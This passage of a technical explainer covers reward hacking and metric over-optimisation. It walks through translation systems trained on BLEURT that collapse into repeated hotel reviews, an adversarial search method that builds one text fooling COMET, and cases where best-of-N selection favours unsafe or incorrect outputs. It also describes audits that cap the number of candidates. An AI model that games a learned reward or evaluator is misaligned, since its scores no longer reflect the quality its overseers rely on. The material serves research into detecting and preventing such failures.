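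Many of the 1,928 outputs other than the two most common reviews must also have been repeats. Those two reviews contribute 0.87 to the entropy, and if the other outputs had all been different, the total would have been 8.28 rather than 6.58. Even 6.58 overstates how varied the outputs were, because the calculation counts two reviews as different if they differ in a single capital letter.

### Why hotel reviews?

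Yan and colleagues give two reasons. First, the English–German data that the translation system originally learned from contains many similar hotel reviews, with sentences such as "The room was clean and comfortable" repeated often. Ordinary training on such frequent text makes it easy for the system to produce more of it. Second, BLEURT doesn't penalise these outputs. The researchers suggest that this also comes from biased training data, since BLEURT's data is related to the translation data.

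The frequency of hotel reviews helps explain the subject of the universal translations, but not the whole collapse. The German–English system trained on the same sentence pairs in reverse, so its English data contained just as many hotel reviews, yet training it on BLEURT caused no collapse.

BLEURT's training data suggests a more specific explanation. According to *BLEURT Checkpoints*, a page that documents the published versions, the version Yan and colleagues used was trained on about 430,000 rated sentence pairs and 160,000 synthetic ones. The synthetic pairs included "perfect" translations, made by copying the reference, and "catastrophic" ones, made of randomly chosen tokens. Neither kind contains a fluent sentence about the wrong subject. The rated pairs probably contain few such sentences, because systems entered in a translation contest seldom turn a news sentence into a hotel review.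 BLEURT may therefore never have learned to give such an output a low score. This is an inference, and Yan and colleagues did not test their own explanation by removing the hotel reviews from the data.

Training would quickly spread a universal phrase, one that scores highly with any reference, once it appeared among the candidates. Most improvements to a translation are specific to its source sentence. For example, raising the probability of "rejected" helps only when the source is about a rejection. But every batch raises the probability of a universal phrase, and after each update the phrase appears in more of the regenerated candidate sets.

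### Translating out of English and into English

BLEURT's effect depended on the direction of translation. This table shows how the scores changed between the end of ordinary training and the version with the highest BLEURT score:

| Direction | Updates to highest BLEURT | BLEURT | BLEU | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | 5,750 | +15.0% | −100% | −435% |
| English–Chinese | 3,500 | +29.0% | −96.8% | −349% |
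| English–Finnish | 1,400 | +2.2% | −51.2% | −8.0% |
| German–English | 100 | +0.4% | −1.3% | +2.6% |
| Chinese–English | 550 | +1.7% | −7.1% | +12.0% |
| Finnish–English | 250 | +0.3% | −3.7% | +1.0% |

A fall of more than 100% means the score became negative. COMET was not part of the reward, so it serves as a separate check. It rose in all three directions into English and fell in all three out of English.

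The largest BLEURT gains came with the worst translations. English–Chinese gained almost twice as much BLEURT as English–German and lost nearly all its BLEU. English–Finnish was in between, with BLEU halved but COMET down by only 8%. Over-optimisation can therefore seriously damage translations without making them as obviously absurd as the German reviews.

A fall in BLEU alone does not show that a model has collapsed. Training on COMET lowered BLEU in all six directions, by 3% to 15%, while the other learned metrics mostly improved. Yan and colleagues suggest that the system learned to match the reference's meaning in different words. On English–German, the sign of collapse was that BLEURT disagreed with every other metric.

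One likely reason for the difference between directions is that BLEURT was trained on more ratings of English. *Learning Compact Metrics for MT* (Pu, Chung and colleagues, 2021) describes the work behind this version of the metric. The training set contained 479,000 rated translations in 12 languages and was "heavily skewed towards English", but it did include ratings for German, Chinese and Finnish.

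Agreement with human ratings, the usual test of a metric, would not have predicted the problem. On contest data from 2020, *BLEURT Checkpoints* reports agreement of 0.228 for translations into English and 0.520 for translations out of English. The two averages cover different languages and systems, so they don't prove that BLEURT is better at judging translations out of English. But someone choosing a reward by these figures would have expected more trouble with translations into English, the direction that turned out to be safe.

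### The BARTScore collapse

Translating into English did not protect the systems trained on BARTScore. The metric is not trained on human ratings. It scores a translation by how probable it is according to BART, a pretrained text-generation network. For translations into English, Yan and colleagues combined the probability of the translation given the reference with the probability of the reference given the translation. For the other directions, they used the probability of the translation given the source.

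BLEU fell by at least 98% in five of the six directions and by 8% in the sixth, Finnish–English. On German–English, the system's most frequent output was "Mallorca!" repeated. The two most common versions, which differ only in length, appeared 141 and 137 times.

Yan and colleagues attribute this to the design of the metric. BARTScore rewards text that is easy for a generator to produce, and repeated simple words are very easy. When they used only the probability of the reference given the translation, training led to universal suffixes, strings that can follow a correct translation without lowering its score.

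### Two ways to prevent the collapse

Yan and colleagues tried two repairs on English–German. One mixes the risk loss with ordinary token-level training:

L = λ · L_risk + (1 − λ) · L_token

With λ = 1, the system trained only on BLEURT and collapsed. As λ fell, the damage to the other metrics gradually disappeared. The best results came at λ = 0.6 and 0.4, where BLEU and BERTScore stayed about the same and the learned metrics improved.

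The token-level loss discourages universal translations because it depends on the probability the system assigns to the human translation of each sentence. A system that produces a hotel review regardless of the source assigns the human translation a very low probability, so this loss is large. The same term also stabilised training for Edunov and colleagues and for Hashimoto and Raman, who were working on other problems.

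Yan and colleagues also found that, before the collapse, training on BLEURT alone had improved BLEURT, COMET and UniTE, another learned metric, more than the mixed loss did, while BLEU and BERTScore had fallen. The early part of the run may therefore have produced a useful system. The rule for choosing a version did not select it, because BLEURT kept rising as the translations turned into reviews.

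The other fix combines two metrics in the reward. Adding BERTScore to BLEURT largely preserved BLEU and BERTScore and significantly improved COMET and UniTE. Combining BLEURT with COMET raised COMET and UniTE by about 14.5%, or about seven points, with little change in the metrics based on matching words. Training on COMET alone raised COMET by 13.4% and UniTE by 10–11%, but lowered BLEU by 15%.

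Combining metrics helps if their faults differ. BLEURT scores the hotel reviews very highly, but COMET gives them a negative score, so they rank below real translations when the two scores are combined. After training on either combination, the entropy of the outputs was 11.55, the same as for human translations.

That entropy shows that the repeated sentences disappeared, but it doesn't measure translation quality. A system that added a different number to each hotel review would score just as high. The evidence for better quality comes entirely from automatic metrics. In the second combination, COMET is both part of the reward and one of the metrics used for evaluation. UniTE was not in the reward, but it builds on XLM-RoBERTa, as COMET does, and may share some of COMET's faults. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that comparing metrics can't reveal a weakness they all share. They did not ask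 human raters to compare the repaired systems with the original one.

Both repairs were also tested in only one direction and with one kind of system. A later paper, *Translation with Thought* (2026), supports the second repair. It reports that training on COMET-type metrics alone made BLEU fall rapidly, and that adding BLEU to the reward let both improve.

### How far the two studies disagree

The experiments differed in several ways at once:

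| | Shu and colleagues | Yan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Directions | Four into English | Three into English, three out of English |
| Metric | BLEURT-Base, English only | BLEURT-20, multilingual |
| Loss | Contrastive-margin | Risk |
| Candidates per sentence | 10 | 12 |
| Optimiser | SGD | Adam |
| Version kept | Highest validation reward | Highest score on the trained metric |
| Human evaluation | Yes | No |

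Translation direction is the explanation with the most evidence. Yan and colleagues used the same metric, loss and optimiser in both directions, and only the systems translating out of English were badly damaged. In the direction both groups tested, their results broadly agree, with BLEURT rising, BLEU falling and the systems still producing translations.

Shu and colleagues could not have found the German reviews with their metric, because BLEURT-Base is English-only. Sellam and colleagues originally trained BLEURT for English, and Google Research began recommending the multilingual BLEURT-20 in October 2021, six months after Shu and colleagues' paper appeared. The two versions are separate networks with different scales, so BLEURT gains from the two studies are not comparable.

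The results differ even for translation into English. Shu and colleagues' Japanese–English system lost 28% of its BLEU score, four times the largest loss Yan and colleagues found when translating into English. Differences in the metric version, training loss or language pair could each explain the gap. The Japanese–English system may also have begun to exploit BLEURT mildly, which an evaluation of 50 items per data set could easily miss.

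Either loss could do more to spread a universal phrase. The contrastive-margin loss stops at a set gap between candidates, which may limit the spread, while the risk loss has no such stopping point. But the risk loss gives little weight to improbable candidates, so if a piece of a hotel review scored highest in a candidate set, the contrastive-margin loss might promote it faster.

English–German training ran for 5,750 updates before BLEURT peaked, and German–English training ran for only 100. These numbers were results of the training, not settings that Yan and colleagues chose, so they do not by themselves explain the difference between the two directions. When the system translated into English, its BLEURT score soon stopped improving, so the version they kept came from early in the run. When it translated out of English, the score could keep rising because the system had found outputs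 that BLEURT overrated.

The difference can't come from how the two groups chose which version of the model to keep, because both kept the one with the highest reward. This rule is harmless while the metric is reliable, but it selects the collapsed system once universal translations score highest on the metric. Frequent validation doesn't help if the model is exploiting the same metric used for validation.

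No experiment separates these explanations. Neither group trained an English–German system on BLEURT-20 with the contrastive-margin loss, or compared the two BLEURT versions on the same Japanese–English system with the same loss. Even Yan and colleagues' comparison between translation directions changes several things at once, including the output language, how well BLEURT judges it and how well the system translates into it.

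### Universal translations in newer metrics

COMET looked much more robust than BLEURT in Yan and colleagues' training runs. But in *Hacking Neural Evaluation Metrics with Single Hub Text*, Deguchi, Chousa and Sakai (2025) found a similar weakness in a later version, COMET-22, by deliberately searching for one text that it would score highly for every source sentence.

COMET converts the source, the translation and the reference into separate vectors and calculates a score from them. Deguchi and colleagues first adjusted the translation's vector to maximise the average score on a set of tuning sentences. They then used another network to find text whose vector was close to the adjusted one. Finally, they went through this text position by position, trying every token in the vocabulary and keeping any replacement that raised the score.

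The result for English–Japanese was a meaningless mixture of Japanese, other languages and symbols. On new test sentences, it scored 79.1 on COMET, while M2M100, a real translation system, scored 71.4. On chrF, which counts matching runs of characters, the meaningless text scored 2.7 and M2M100 scored 21.4. A single text for English–German also beat M2M100 on COMET, though only by 67.8 to 66.0.

Before the token-by-token search, the English–Japanese text scored only 61.3, well below M2M100's score. COMET's weakness was therefore harder to find than BLEURT's, and ordinary training may never reach it. Yan and colleagues' favourable result for COMET applies only to the outputs their training reached, usually within a few hundred updates, so it does not show that COMET has no universal translations.

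Knowles, Larkin and Lo (2025), in *MSLC25*, tested the metrics in that year's WMT contest on unusually poor translations. In 2023, the same series of tests had revealed "universal scores", particular scores that a metric assigns very often, which the researchers likened to universal translations. They did not see these in the 2025 metrics, but one metric rated a system whose output was almost entirely nonsense about as highly as the systems entered in the contest. The poor translations came from early stages of ordinary training, so they had not been optimised to exploit any metric. *Mending the Holes* (2026) reports that flaws in MetricX still lead to reward hacking when translations are optimised for its scores.

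## How picking the highest score from a fixed set misleads

Yan and colleagues' English–German system took thousands of updates to end up producing hotel reviews, and each update could make the reviews more common among the next candidates. Best-of-N has no such feedback because the generator never changes, but selection alone can still return worse outputs as N grows. Whether this happens depends on the metric's errors on the outputs it scores highest.

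### A guarantee that needs the largest error

Let T(Y) be the true reward of a candidate and P(Y) its proxy reward. Suppose the two differ by at most ε on every candidate in the set. Let Ŷ be the candidate with the highest proxy reward and Y° the one with the highest true reward. Then

T(Ŷ) ≥ P(Ŷ) − ε ≥ P(Y°) − ε ≥ T(Y°) − 2ε

The outer steps use the limit on the error, and the middle step holds because Ŷ has the highest proxy reward. The pick is therefore at most 2ε worse than the best candidate. The gap reaches 2ε only if the metric scores the best candidate ε too low and the pick ε too high. With ε = 0.1, for example, candidates worth 0.70 and 0.50 could both score 0.60.

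Large errors don't affect which candidate is picked if they are all the same. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives the example of a metric that adds a constant to every true reward. All its scores are wrong, but it ranks every candidate correctly. More generally, the true reward lost by picking the highest-scoring candidate can't exceed the difference between the largest and the smallest error in the set.

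Tests of metrics report average error, but the bound depends on the largest error, ε. In the earlier surname example, the average error was only 0.005, but ε is 0.5, so the bound allows a loss of 1, the full range of the scale. The metric overrated one translation in a hundred, and best-of-N returns such a translation whenever the set contains one. The expected error of the chosen translation is therefore 0.5 · (1 − 0.99^N), which is 0.005 for one candidate, 0.05 for ten and 0.32 for a hundred.

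A metric's average error does support a weaker guarantee about the candidate it picks. The squared error of the pick can't exceed the sum of the squared errors of all N candidates, so on average it is at most N times the metric's mean squared error. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) bounds the loss of best-of-N using this kind of average and a measure of how readily the generator produces good outputs. It also shows that the best possible bound for best-of-N shrinks only as the two-thirds power of the root-mean-square error, so reducing that error by a factor of 1,000 would tighten the bound only by a factor of 100.

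### The optimiser's curse

Even an unbiased metric overrates, on average, the candidate with the highest score. Suppose each candidate's true reward and error are independent, and both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The proxy reward is their sum, so its standard deviation is √2. The highest of ten standard normal draws averages 1.54, so the winner of ten candidates has an average proxy reward of 1.54 · √2 = 2.18. True reward and error have equal variance, so on average each makes up half of any given score. The winner's expected true reward is therefore 1.09.

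The selected candidate's score is twice its true value, but selection still helps. A random candidate would be worth 0 on average, and one chosen with a perfect metric would be worth 1.54. Choosing with the noisy metric achieves about 70% of that gain.

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect in decision analysis, where people estimate the value of several options and choose the highest estimate. With three options of equal value and standard normal errors, the winning estimate is too high by 0.85 on average. The excess shrinks as the true values move apart, to 0.54 when they are one unit apart and 0.21 when they are two units apart, according to corrected figures that Smith and Winkler (2007) published after finding an error in their simulation. The best option has the highest estimate in 73% of cases at one unit and 92% at two. Winning scores should therefore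 be most inflated, relative to the metric's error, when beam candidates are nearly identical, although choosing the wrong candidate then loses little quality.

Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian remedy, replacing each score with the expected true reward given that score. In the example with ten candidates, this halves every score. The estimate is then right on average, but the ranking and the pick stay the same.

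The correction changes the pick only when the metric is more reliable for some candidates than for others. Suppose again that true rewards are standard normal. If one candidate's error has a standard deviation of 0.5, its score of 1 implies an expected true reward of 0.8. If another's error has a standard deviation of 2, its score of 3 implies only 0.6. Best-of-N returns the second candidate, which is probably worse. BLEURT's trouble with rare names suggests that its errors vary between candidates in this way.

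Azizzadenesheli, Dang and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Selection with Noisy Observations*, proved that the damage from uneven errors has no limit. They construct sets in which every score is an unbiased estimate, but most are exact and a few are very noisy. One of the noisy candidates nearly always has the highest score, so the pick is worth at most four times the average candidate. A better rule would get at least half the value of the best candidate, which can be far more than that.

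The winner's curse also inflates estimates of how much selection has helped. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) simulated a program that assigns refugees to cities where a model predicts they will find work. No assignment in the simulation could beat a random one, yet judging the chosen assignments by a model's predictions showed employment gains of about 60%. Bastani and colleagues also prove that evaluating with a second model trained on separate data doesn't reliably solve the problem, even when both models are accurate on ordinary data. Two models of the same kind can share a bias, and the selected cases tend to be those where that bias raises the predictions. The winner's average proxy reward is therefore no evidence of its quality, and a second metric trained on similar ratings may not be much better.

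### When another candidate makes the pick worse

In the normal example, a higher score always means a higher expected true reward, so more candidates always help. This isn't true of every metric. Azizzadenesheli and colleagues mention a case where the true reward is −1 or 1 and the error is −10 or 10, with all four combinations equally likely. A score of 9 can only be −1 + 10, and a score of −9 can only be 1 − 10, so the output that scores 9 has the lower true reward.

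We can analyse selection by using the proxy reward to rank everything the generator might write for an input. An output's quantile u is the probability that a random output from the generator scores lower, so an output at u = 0.95 scores higher than 95% of what the generator writes. Let Q(u) be the mean true reward of outputs at quantile u.

A random output is equally likely to fall at any quantile between 0 and 1. The highest-scoring of N independent outputs lies below u only if all N do, which has probability u^N. The derivative, N·u^(N−1), is the probability density of the pick's quantile. Averaging Q over it gives the expected true reward of best-of-N:

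V(N) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · N·u^(N−1) du

*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) builds its analysis on this identity and credits it to *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025). The identity depends only on how the metric ranks outputs, so rescaling the scores doesn't affect it. It assumes independent samples and no tied scores. Beam search candidates, like those of Shu and colleagues, are not independent, so the identity is only a rough guide for them.

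As N grows, the density concentrates near u = 1. With 64 candidates, the pick comes from the top 1% of outputs nearly half the time. Suppose a metric ranks outputs perfectly except for the top 5%, which are worthless: Q(u) = u up to 0.95, and 0 above it. The integral then comes to

V(N) = N/(N + 1) · 0.95^(N+1)

| N | Chance that the pick is worthless | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.45 |
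| 2 | 10% | 0.57 |
| 4 | 19% | 0.62 |
| 10 | 40% | 0.52 |
| 14 | 51% | 0.43 |
| 50 | 92% | 0.07 |

The pick is best with four candidates, and with 14 or more it is worse than a random output. Yet this metric orders about 90% of random pairs correctly, which gives a Kendall's τ of 0.81, compared with BLEURT's best result of 0.625 in Sellam and colleagues' tests. A metric could therefore score very well on the usual measure and still do worse than random choice among 14 candidates.

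The gain from one more candidate has a similar formula:

V(N + 1) − V(N) = ∫ u^N · (1 − u) dQ(u)

A new candidate changes the pick only if it outscores the current best. The weight u^N · (1 − u) is the probability that the current best lies below quantile u and the new candidate lies above it. In the example, adding a fifth candidate gains 0.032 from the part of Q that rises and loses 0.039 from the drop at 0.95, so the pick gets slightly worse.

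Gui and colleagues use this formula to prove that V(N) never changes direction more often than Q does. If Q never falls, adding candidates never lowers V(N). If Q rises and then falls, V(N) either has a single peak or falls from the start, so one can safely stop at the first N where adding another candidate doesn't raise V(N). Khalaf and colleagues call a rise followed by a fall inevitable for a broad class of selection methods, but Wahi notes that their analysis also covers cases of steady improvement.

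The weight is largest at u = N/(N + 1), so small sets rarely reveal faults in the very highest-scoring outputs. If a fault affects only the top-scoring 0.01% of outputs, the chance that best-of-10 picks one of them is 0.1%. With 10,000 candidates the chance is 63%, so a test with up to 100 candidates can't show that picking from 10,000 is safe.

### Why the shape of the error matters

Whether Q falls at the top depends on how quickly large errors become rare. Suppose half of a generator's outputs are good (true reward 1) and half are bad (true reward 0). The metric's score is the true reward plus an independent error with density p. An output with score s is either good with error s − 1 or bad with error s, so the odds that it is good are p(s − 1) / p(s). The table gives the resulting probabilities for four kinds of error.

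| Error | Score 3 | Score 6 | Score 10 | Score 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, standard deviation 1 | 0.92 | 0.996 | 0.9999 | 1.00 |
| Laplace, scale 1 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Student-t, 3 degrees of freedom | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Gaussian, standard deviation 1 for good outputs and 1.5 for bad | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

When errors are Gaussian, their probability falls by a larger factor with each extra unit of size. An error of 10 is thousands of times rarer than one of 9, so a score of 10 almost certainly belongs to a good output. Gui and colleagues prove that, in this case, the expected true reward keeps rising towards its maximum as N grows, although very slowly.

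The Laplace density falls by the same factor for each unit of distance from its centre, so the odds that a candidate is good stop improving once its score passes 1. The expected true reward of the top-scoring candidate levels off, at 0.73 in this example, and adding more candidates after that wastes computation.

The Student-t distribution has heavy tails, so extreme values are fairly common. An error of 100 is almost as likely as one of 99, so a score of 100 is almost no evidence of quality. As N grows, the pick becomes no better than a random output. Smaller sets do better than random, so there is a best N, which is 11 in this example. With five degrees of freedom, the tails are lighter and the best N is between 22 and 24. Mixing in even a small share of heavy-tailed errors eventually has the same effect, but the rarer they are, the larger N has to be.

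In the last row, the errors are Gaussian but depend on the true reward. They are widest for the bad outputs, so those outputs get the highest scores. Best-of-N therefore eventually returns only bad outputs, which is worse than choosing at random. This case is more worrying than heavy tails, because a metric might well be least reliable on unusual, poor outputs that were missing from its training data.

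A simulation in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) combines this kind of error with a safety filter. About 2% of the outputs that pass the filter are unsafe, but the reward model is more likely to overrate them by a large amount than it is the safe ones. Unsafe outputs make up 2.3% of selections at N = 1 and 99.96% at N = 8,192, while the mean true reward falls from 0.79 to 0.20. Choosing at random among the outputs that pass keeps the unsafe share near 2%.

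Gui and colleagues checked their theory in simulations with up to 512 candidates. When true rewards were uniformly distributed, the true reward of the chosen candidate never declined as candidates were added if the metric's errors were Gaussian, but always did if they followed a Student-t distribution with six or fewer degrees of freedom. With 30 degrees of freedom, the theory predicts a decline, but only beyond 512 candidates. A more accurate metric delayed the decline but did not prevent it. With the heaviest-tailed errors, raising the metric's correlation with true reward from 0.5 to 0.95 moved the peak from 12 candidates to 32. In one simulation where errors were widest for bad outputs, the metric ranked 83% of pairs correctly, but the picks still got worse beyond 32 candidates.

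### Catastrophic Goodhart

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, had reached a related result for a procedure that accepts any output scoring above a threshold. Best-of-N with a large N is similar, since it returns outputs from roughly the top 1/N. Suppose the error is independent of the true reward. If the error has a much heavier tail than the true reward, the expected true reward returns to the original average as the threshold rises, however high the scores become. They call this catastrophic Goodhart. If the error's tail is light enough and the true reward has no upper limit, the expected true reward instead grows without limit as the threshold rises.

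During training, developers often penalise KL divergence from the original model to limit over-optimisation, but the penalty offers little protection against heavy-tailed errors. Suppose proxy rewards follow a Student-t distribution with three degrees of freedom. A model could behave as before 99% of the time and produce an output scoring above 1,000 the other 1%. Its average proxy reward would be at least 10, with a KL divergence of only about 0.15 nats. If it instead produced an output scoring above 100,000 once in 10,000 times, the average would still be at least 10, but the KL divergence would fall to about 0.002 nats. The true reward would hardly change in either case.

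Actual reward models don't seem to have such tails. When Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model with the reward model Starling-7B, the scores were roughly normally distributed. They also searched directly for token sequences with extreme scores. The best one scored 2.2, compared with 0.3 for ordinary responses, but the chat model was extremely unlikely to write it. A policy that used it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13 nats from the chat model and raise the average score by only about 0.02.

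Over-optimisation shouldn't occur when errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, but experiments had found it anyway. Kwa and colleagues think this is because the errors depend on the true reward, in which case even unbiased, light-tailed errors can cause over-optimisation. In their example, true rewards are standard normal, and the metric is exact except for outputs with true rewards between −1 and 1, where it adds a wide Gaussian error. The very highest scores then come almost entirely from this mediocre group. Kwa and colleagues state that the expected true reward tends to 0 as the score threshold for selection rises. By Gui and colleagues' result for Gaussian errors, it should tend to 1, the top of the group. In either case, selecting for very high scores misses the excellent outputs, even though the metric scores them correctly.

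### Tests on real candidate pools

Gui and colleagues then looked for declines in practice. They had the open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct write 256 answers to each of 500 competition and 1,319 school mathematics problems. Four reward models scored each answer with and without the question. Only one of the 16 resulting curves showed a statistically clear decline. When the reward model Tulu-3 8B scored the competition answers without the question, accuracy peaked at N = 4 and was six percentage points lower at N = 256.

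Replacing the question with the words "[Question omitted]" made the clear decline disappear, so the missing question alone was not enough to cause it. In the failing condition, the answer appeared where the user's message normally goes, and this unfamiliar format may have caused the decline.

A larger test used PPE, a public collection with 32 responses per prompt from four language models. Gui and colleagues combined 13 reward models with five tasks, which gave 65 cases. For each case they calculated the tail excess, which is the accuracy of the four highest-scoring responses minus the accuracy of all 32. A negative value means that the responses the reward model rates highest are worse than average. This happened in six cases, all of them on MBPP+, a set of Python programming problems:

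| Reward model | Ranking accuracy | Best N | Accuracy lost by N = 32 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-7B | 0.54 | 2 | 5.9 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.51 | 2 | 4.3 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 0.46 | 1 | 4.5 |
| InternLM2-7B | 0.45 | 1 | 17.1 |
| Nemotron-340B | 0.48 | 1 | 7.6 |
| Starling-7B | 0.39 | 1 | 16.5 |

Only Eurus-7B showed a clear rise and then a clear fall as the number of candidates grew. Four of the others made results worse as soon as there were two candidates to choose from. Their ranking accuracy was below the 0.5 expected from random scores, so they rank programs badly in general, not just among the top-scoring ones, and an ordinary accuracy test on code would have shown this.

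The incorrect programs with the highest scores looked polished. Compared with other incorrect programs, they were about 13% longer and more likely to run without syntax errors, define the required function and include a comment describing it. These are only correlations, but they suggest that the reward models' scores depended partly on a program's appearance.

The same reward model could be safe with one generator and harmful with another. For Eurus-7B, the tail excess was +0.13 on programs by Llama-3-8B and −0.13 on programs by Claude 3 Haiku. The tail excess also changed sign between generators for the other five reward models in the table. An N that is safe for one generator may therefore be unsafe after the generator is upgraded, even if the metric stays the same.

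Starling-7B also appears in Kwa and colleagues' study, where the distribution of its scores looked reassuringly normal. The tasks differ, but the shape of the distribution seems to be a poor guide to whether the high-scoring candidates are any good. Gui and colleagues confirmed this directly, finding that the spread of the highest scores was a poor predictor of which cases would fail.

### Capping the number of candidates

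Gui and colleagues turn the tail excess into an audit. It needs a sample of prompts whose candidates have known true rewards:

1. Split the prompts into two halves, and calculate the tail excess on one half.
2. If it is negative, find the N with the highest true reward on that half and use it as the cap. Otherwise keep the full N, here 32.
3. Measure the effect of the cap on the other half, then swap the halves and repeat.

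In the six cases with a negative tail excess, the cap raised accuracy by an average of 9.2 percentage points compared with best-of-32. The average gain across all 65 cases was smaller, at 0.85 points, because the audit usually leaves N unchanged. A softer selection rule, which sometimes returns lower-scoring candidates, did about as well.

The tail excess predicted where a cap would help about as well as ordinary ranking accuracy did. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, the tail excess scored 0.983 and ranking accuracy 0.972, a difference that could easily be random. The tail excess has the practical advantage of relating directly to a particular N, since the top four of 32 responses are about what best-of-8 selects from.

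None of these tests involved translation, where no program can check an answer. An audit of BLEURT or COMET would need people to rate the highest-scoring candidates and a random sample from the same sets. Rating only random translations would be less useful, because they would include few of the candidates that a large N selects.

### Competition between correct and incorrect answers

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) describes the same problem as a competition between correct and incorrect answers. If a share p of a generator's answers is correct, a set of N contains about Np correct answers and N(1 − p) incorrect ones. Best-of-N succeeds if the highest-scoring correct answer scores above every incorrect one.

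For small N, what matters is which kind usually scores higher. For large N, it is which kind has the heavier upper tail. This gives four patterns:

| | Correct answers have the heavier upper tail | Incorrect answers have the heavier upper tail |
|---|---|---|
| A correct answer usually outscores an incorrect one | Accuracy rises | Accuracy rises, then falls |
| An incorrect answer usually outscores a correct one | Accuracy falls, then rises | Accuracy falls |

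If both kinds of score are Gaussian, the one with the larger standard deviation has the heavier upper tail. Let the correct answers have mean μ₁ and standard deviation σ₁, and the incorrect ones μ₀ and σ₀. The highest of n Gaussian scores is roughly μ + σ·√(2 ln n). When the correct answers have the higher mean but the incorrect ones the larger spread, the two maxima meet at about

n = exp( (μ₁ − μ₀)² / (2 · (σ₀ − σ₁)²) )

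Above roughly this number of candidates, n, the highest-scoring answer tends to be incorrect. The threshold is very sensitive to the standard deviations of the scores. With means one unit apart and standard deviations of 1 and 1.5, n is 7. If the larger standard deviation is 1.25 instead, n is about 3,000.

Yano and colleagues examined six highly ranked reward models on mathematics and programming problems, with 10,000 answers to each problem. Correct answers had higher average scores, but the scores of incorrect answers often varied more, which is the condition under which accuracy rises and then falls. They take this as a sign that reward hacking is frequent in practice, whereas Gui and colleagues found it rare.

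The two results are compatible. A larger spread among incorrect answers guarantees an eventual decline only if the scores are Gaussian, and even then, according to the formula, the turning point may be far beyond the 32 or 256 candidates in Gui and colleagues' pools. The studies also used mostly different reward models, and Gui and colleagues averaged over problems, which can hide declines on some of them.

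An imperfect metric slows the rise in accuracy as the number of candidates, N, grows, even when accuracy keeps rising. If each answer has a 10% chance of being correct, a set of 50 contains at least one correct answer 99.5% of the time. With perfect selection, the failure rate shrinks exponentially as N grows. Yano and colleagues find that the failure rate shrinks only as a power of N when an imperfect metric gives Gaussian scores.

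They also propose a stopping rule that needs no correct answers. After each new candidate, a program fits two overlapping Gaussian distributions to the scores so far and treats the one with the higher mean as the scores of correct answers. If the lower one has the larger spread, the program calculates n from the formula and stops once the set has reached that size, but never before 32 candidates. With the reward model RAMO-Llama3.1-8B, for which accuracy declined particularly often, the rule beat ordinary best-of-N on the problems where accuracy declined, and used fewer candidates. It did not improve accuracy on the other problems.

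The rule depends on correct answers scoring higher on average, which they don't in the cases where a cap is most needed. On MBPP+, four of the reward models in Gui and colleagues' study ranked programs less accurately than chance, so the rule would probably treat the incorrect programs as correct. The rule also never stops before 32 candidates, so it could not have prevented the losses in that table. Gui and colleagues' audit would catch them, but it needs labelled answers.

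### What a fixed set does limit

Best-of-N can only return an output that the generator sampled, so it can't make any output more than N times as likely as before. If the generator writes a particular output with probability q, the chance that at least one of N independent samples produces it is at most N · q. The same bound holds for any group of outputs, such as all those that contain a serious error.

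If an ordinary translation system produced the German hotel review for one in a million unrelated source sentences, best-of-10 with BLEURT would return it for at most one in 100,000. After training on BLEURT, the review and its near-duplicate made up 36% of the output. The meaningless text that Deguchi and colleagues constructed for COMET is even less of a danger to best-of-N, because no translation system is likely to produce it. Wahi points out that the risk depends on how often the original model produces an exploit and how many candidates one draws.

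The limit protects much less against common faults. If 1% of candidates contain a surname that the metric overrates, picking from ten candidates can raise the share of selected translations that contain one to nearly 10%, and picking from a hundred can raise it to 63%. The limit also applies to improvements. If the generator writes an excellent translation once in 10,000 attempts, best-of-10 will return one at most once in 1,000 selections, however good the metric is.

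## How over-optimisation grows with optimisation and shrinks with data

Best-of-N can make an output at most N times as likely as before, but training has no such limit. Researchers usually describe both by plotting the true reward against KL divergence, which measures how far a system has moved from its starting point.

### KL divergence as a scale of optimisation

Let p(Y) be an output's original probability and q(Y) its probability after optimisation. The KL divergence is the average log-ratio of the two, taken over the outputs of the optimised system:

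KL = Σ q(Y) · log( q(Y) / p(Y) )

KL divergence is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. If a system stops producing the worse half of its outputs and produces each of the others twice as often, the ratio of new to old probability is 2 for every output it still produces, and the KL divergence is log 2, or about 0.69 nats.

For best-of-N, the value follows from the quantile density in the last section. The pick's quantile u has density N·u^(N−1) and a random output's has density 1, so

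KL = ∫₀¹ N·u^(N−1) · log( N·u^(N−1) ) du = log N − (N − 1)/N

This gives 0.19 nats for two candidates, 1.40 for ten, 3.86 for 128 and 8.01 for 8,192. Once N is large, multiplying the number of candidates by ten adds only about 2.3 nats.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula, which many papers treat as exact, is only an upper bound. If a generator has two possible outputs, both equally likely, the KL divergence can never exceed 0.69 nats, however large N is. The formula is accurate when the same output is unlikely to appear twice in the candidate set. If no output has a probability above δ, the formula is too high by at most 2N(N − 1)δ. For long chat answers δ is tiny, but a translation system might give its most likely translation of a short sentence a probability of 0.2, and then the formula can be far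 too high. The formula doesn't apply to beam search, whose candidates are not independent samples.

Researchers often plot rewards against d = √KL because the relationship is then closer to linear. The highest of N normally distributed scores grows roughly as √(log N), and for large N the KL divergence is close to log N.

### Curves that rise and fall

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) found in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* that as they optimised summaries harder against a reward model, human raters liked them more at first and then less. With enough optimisation, the reward model's scores correlated negatively with human preferences.

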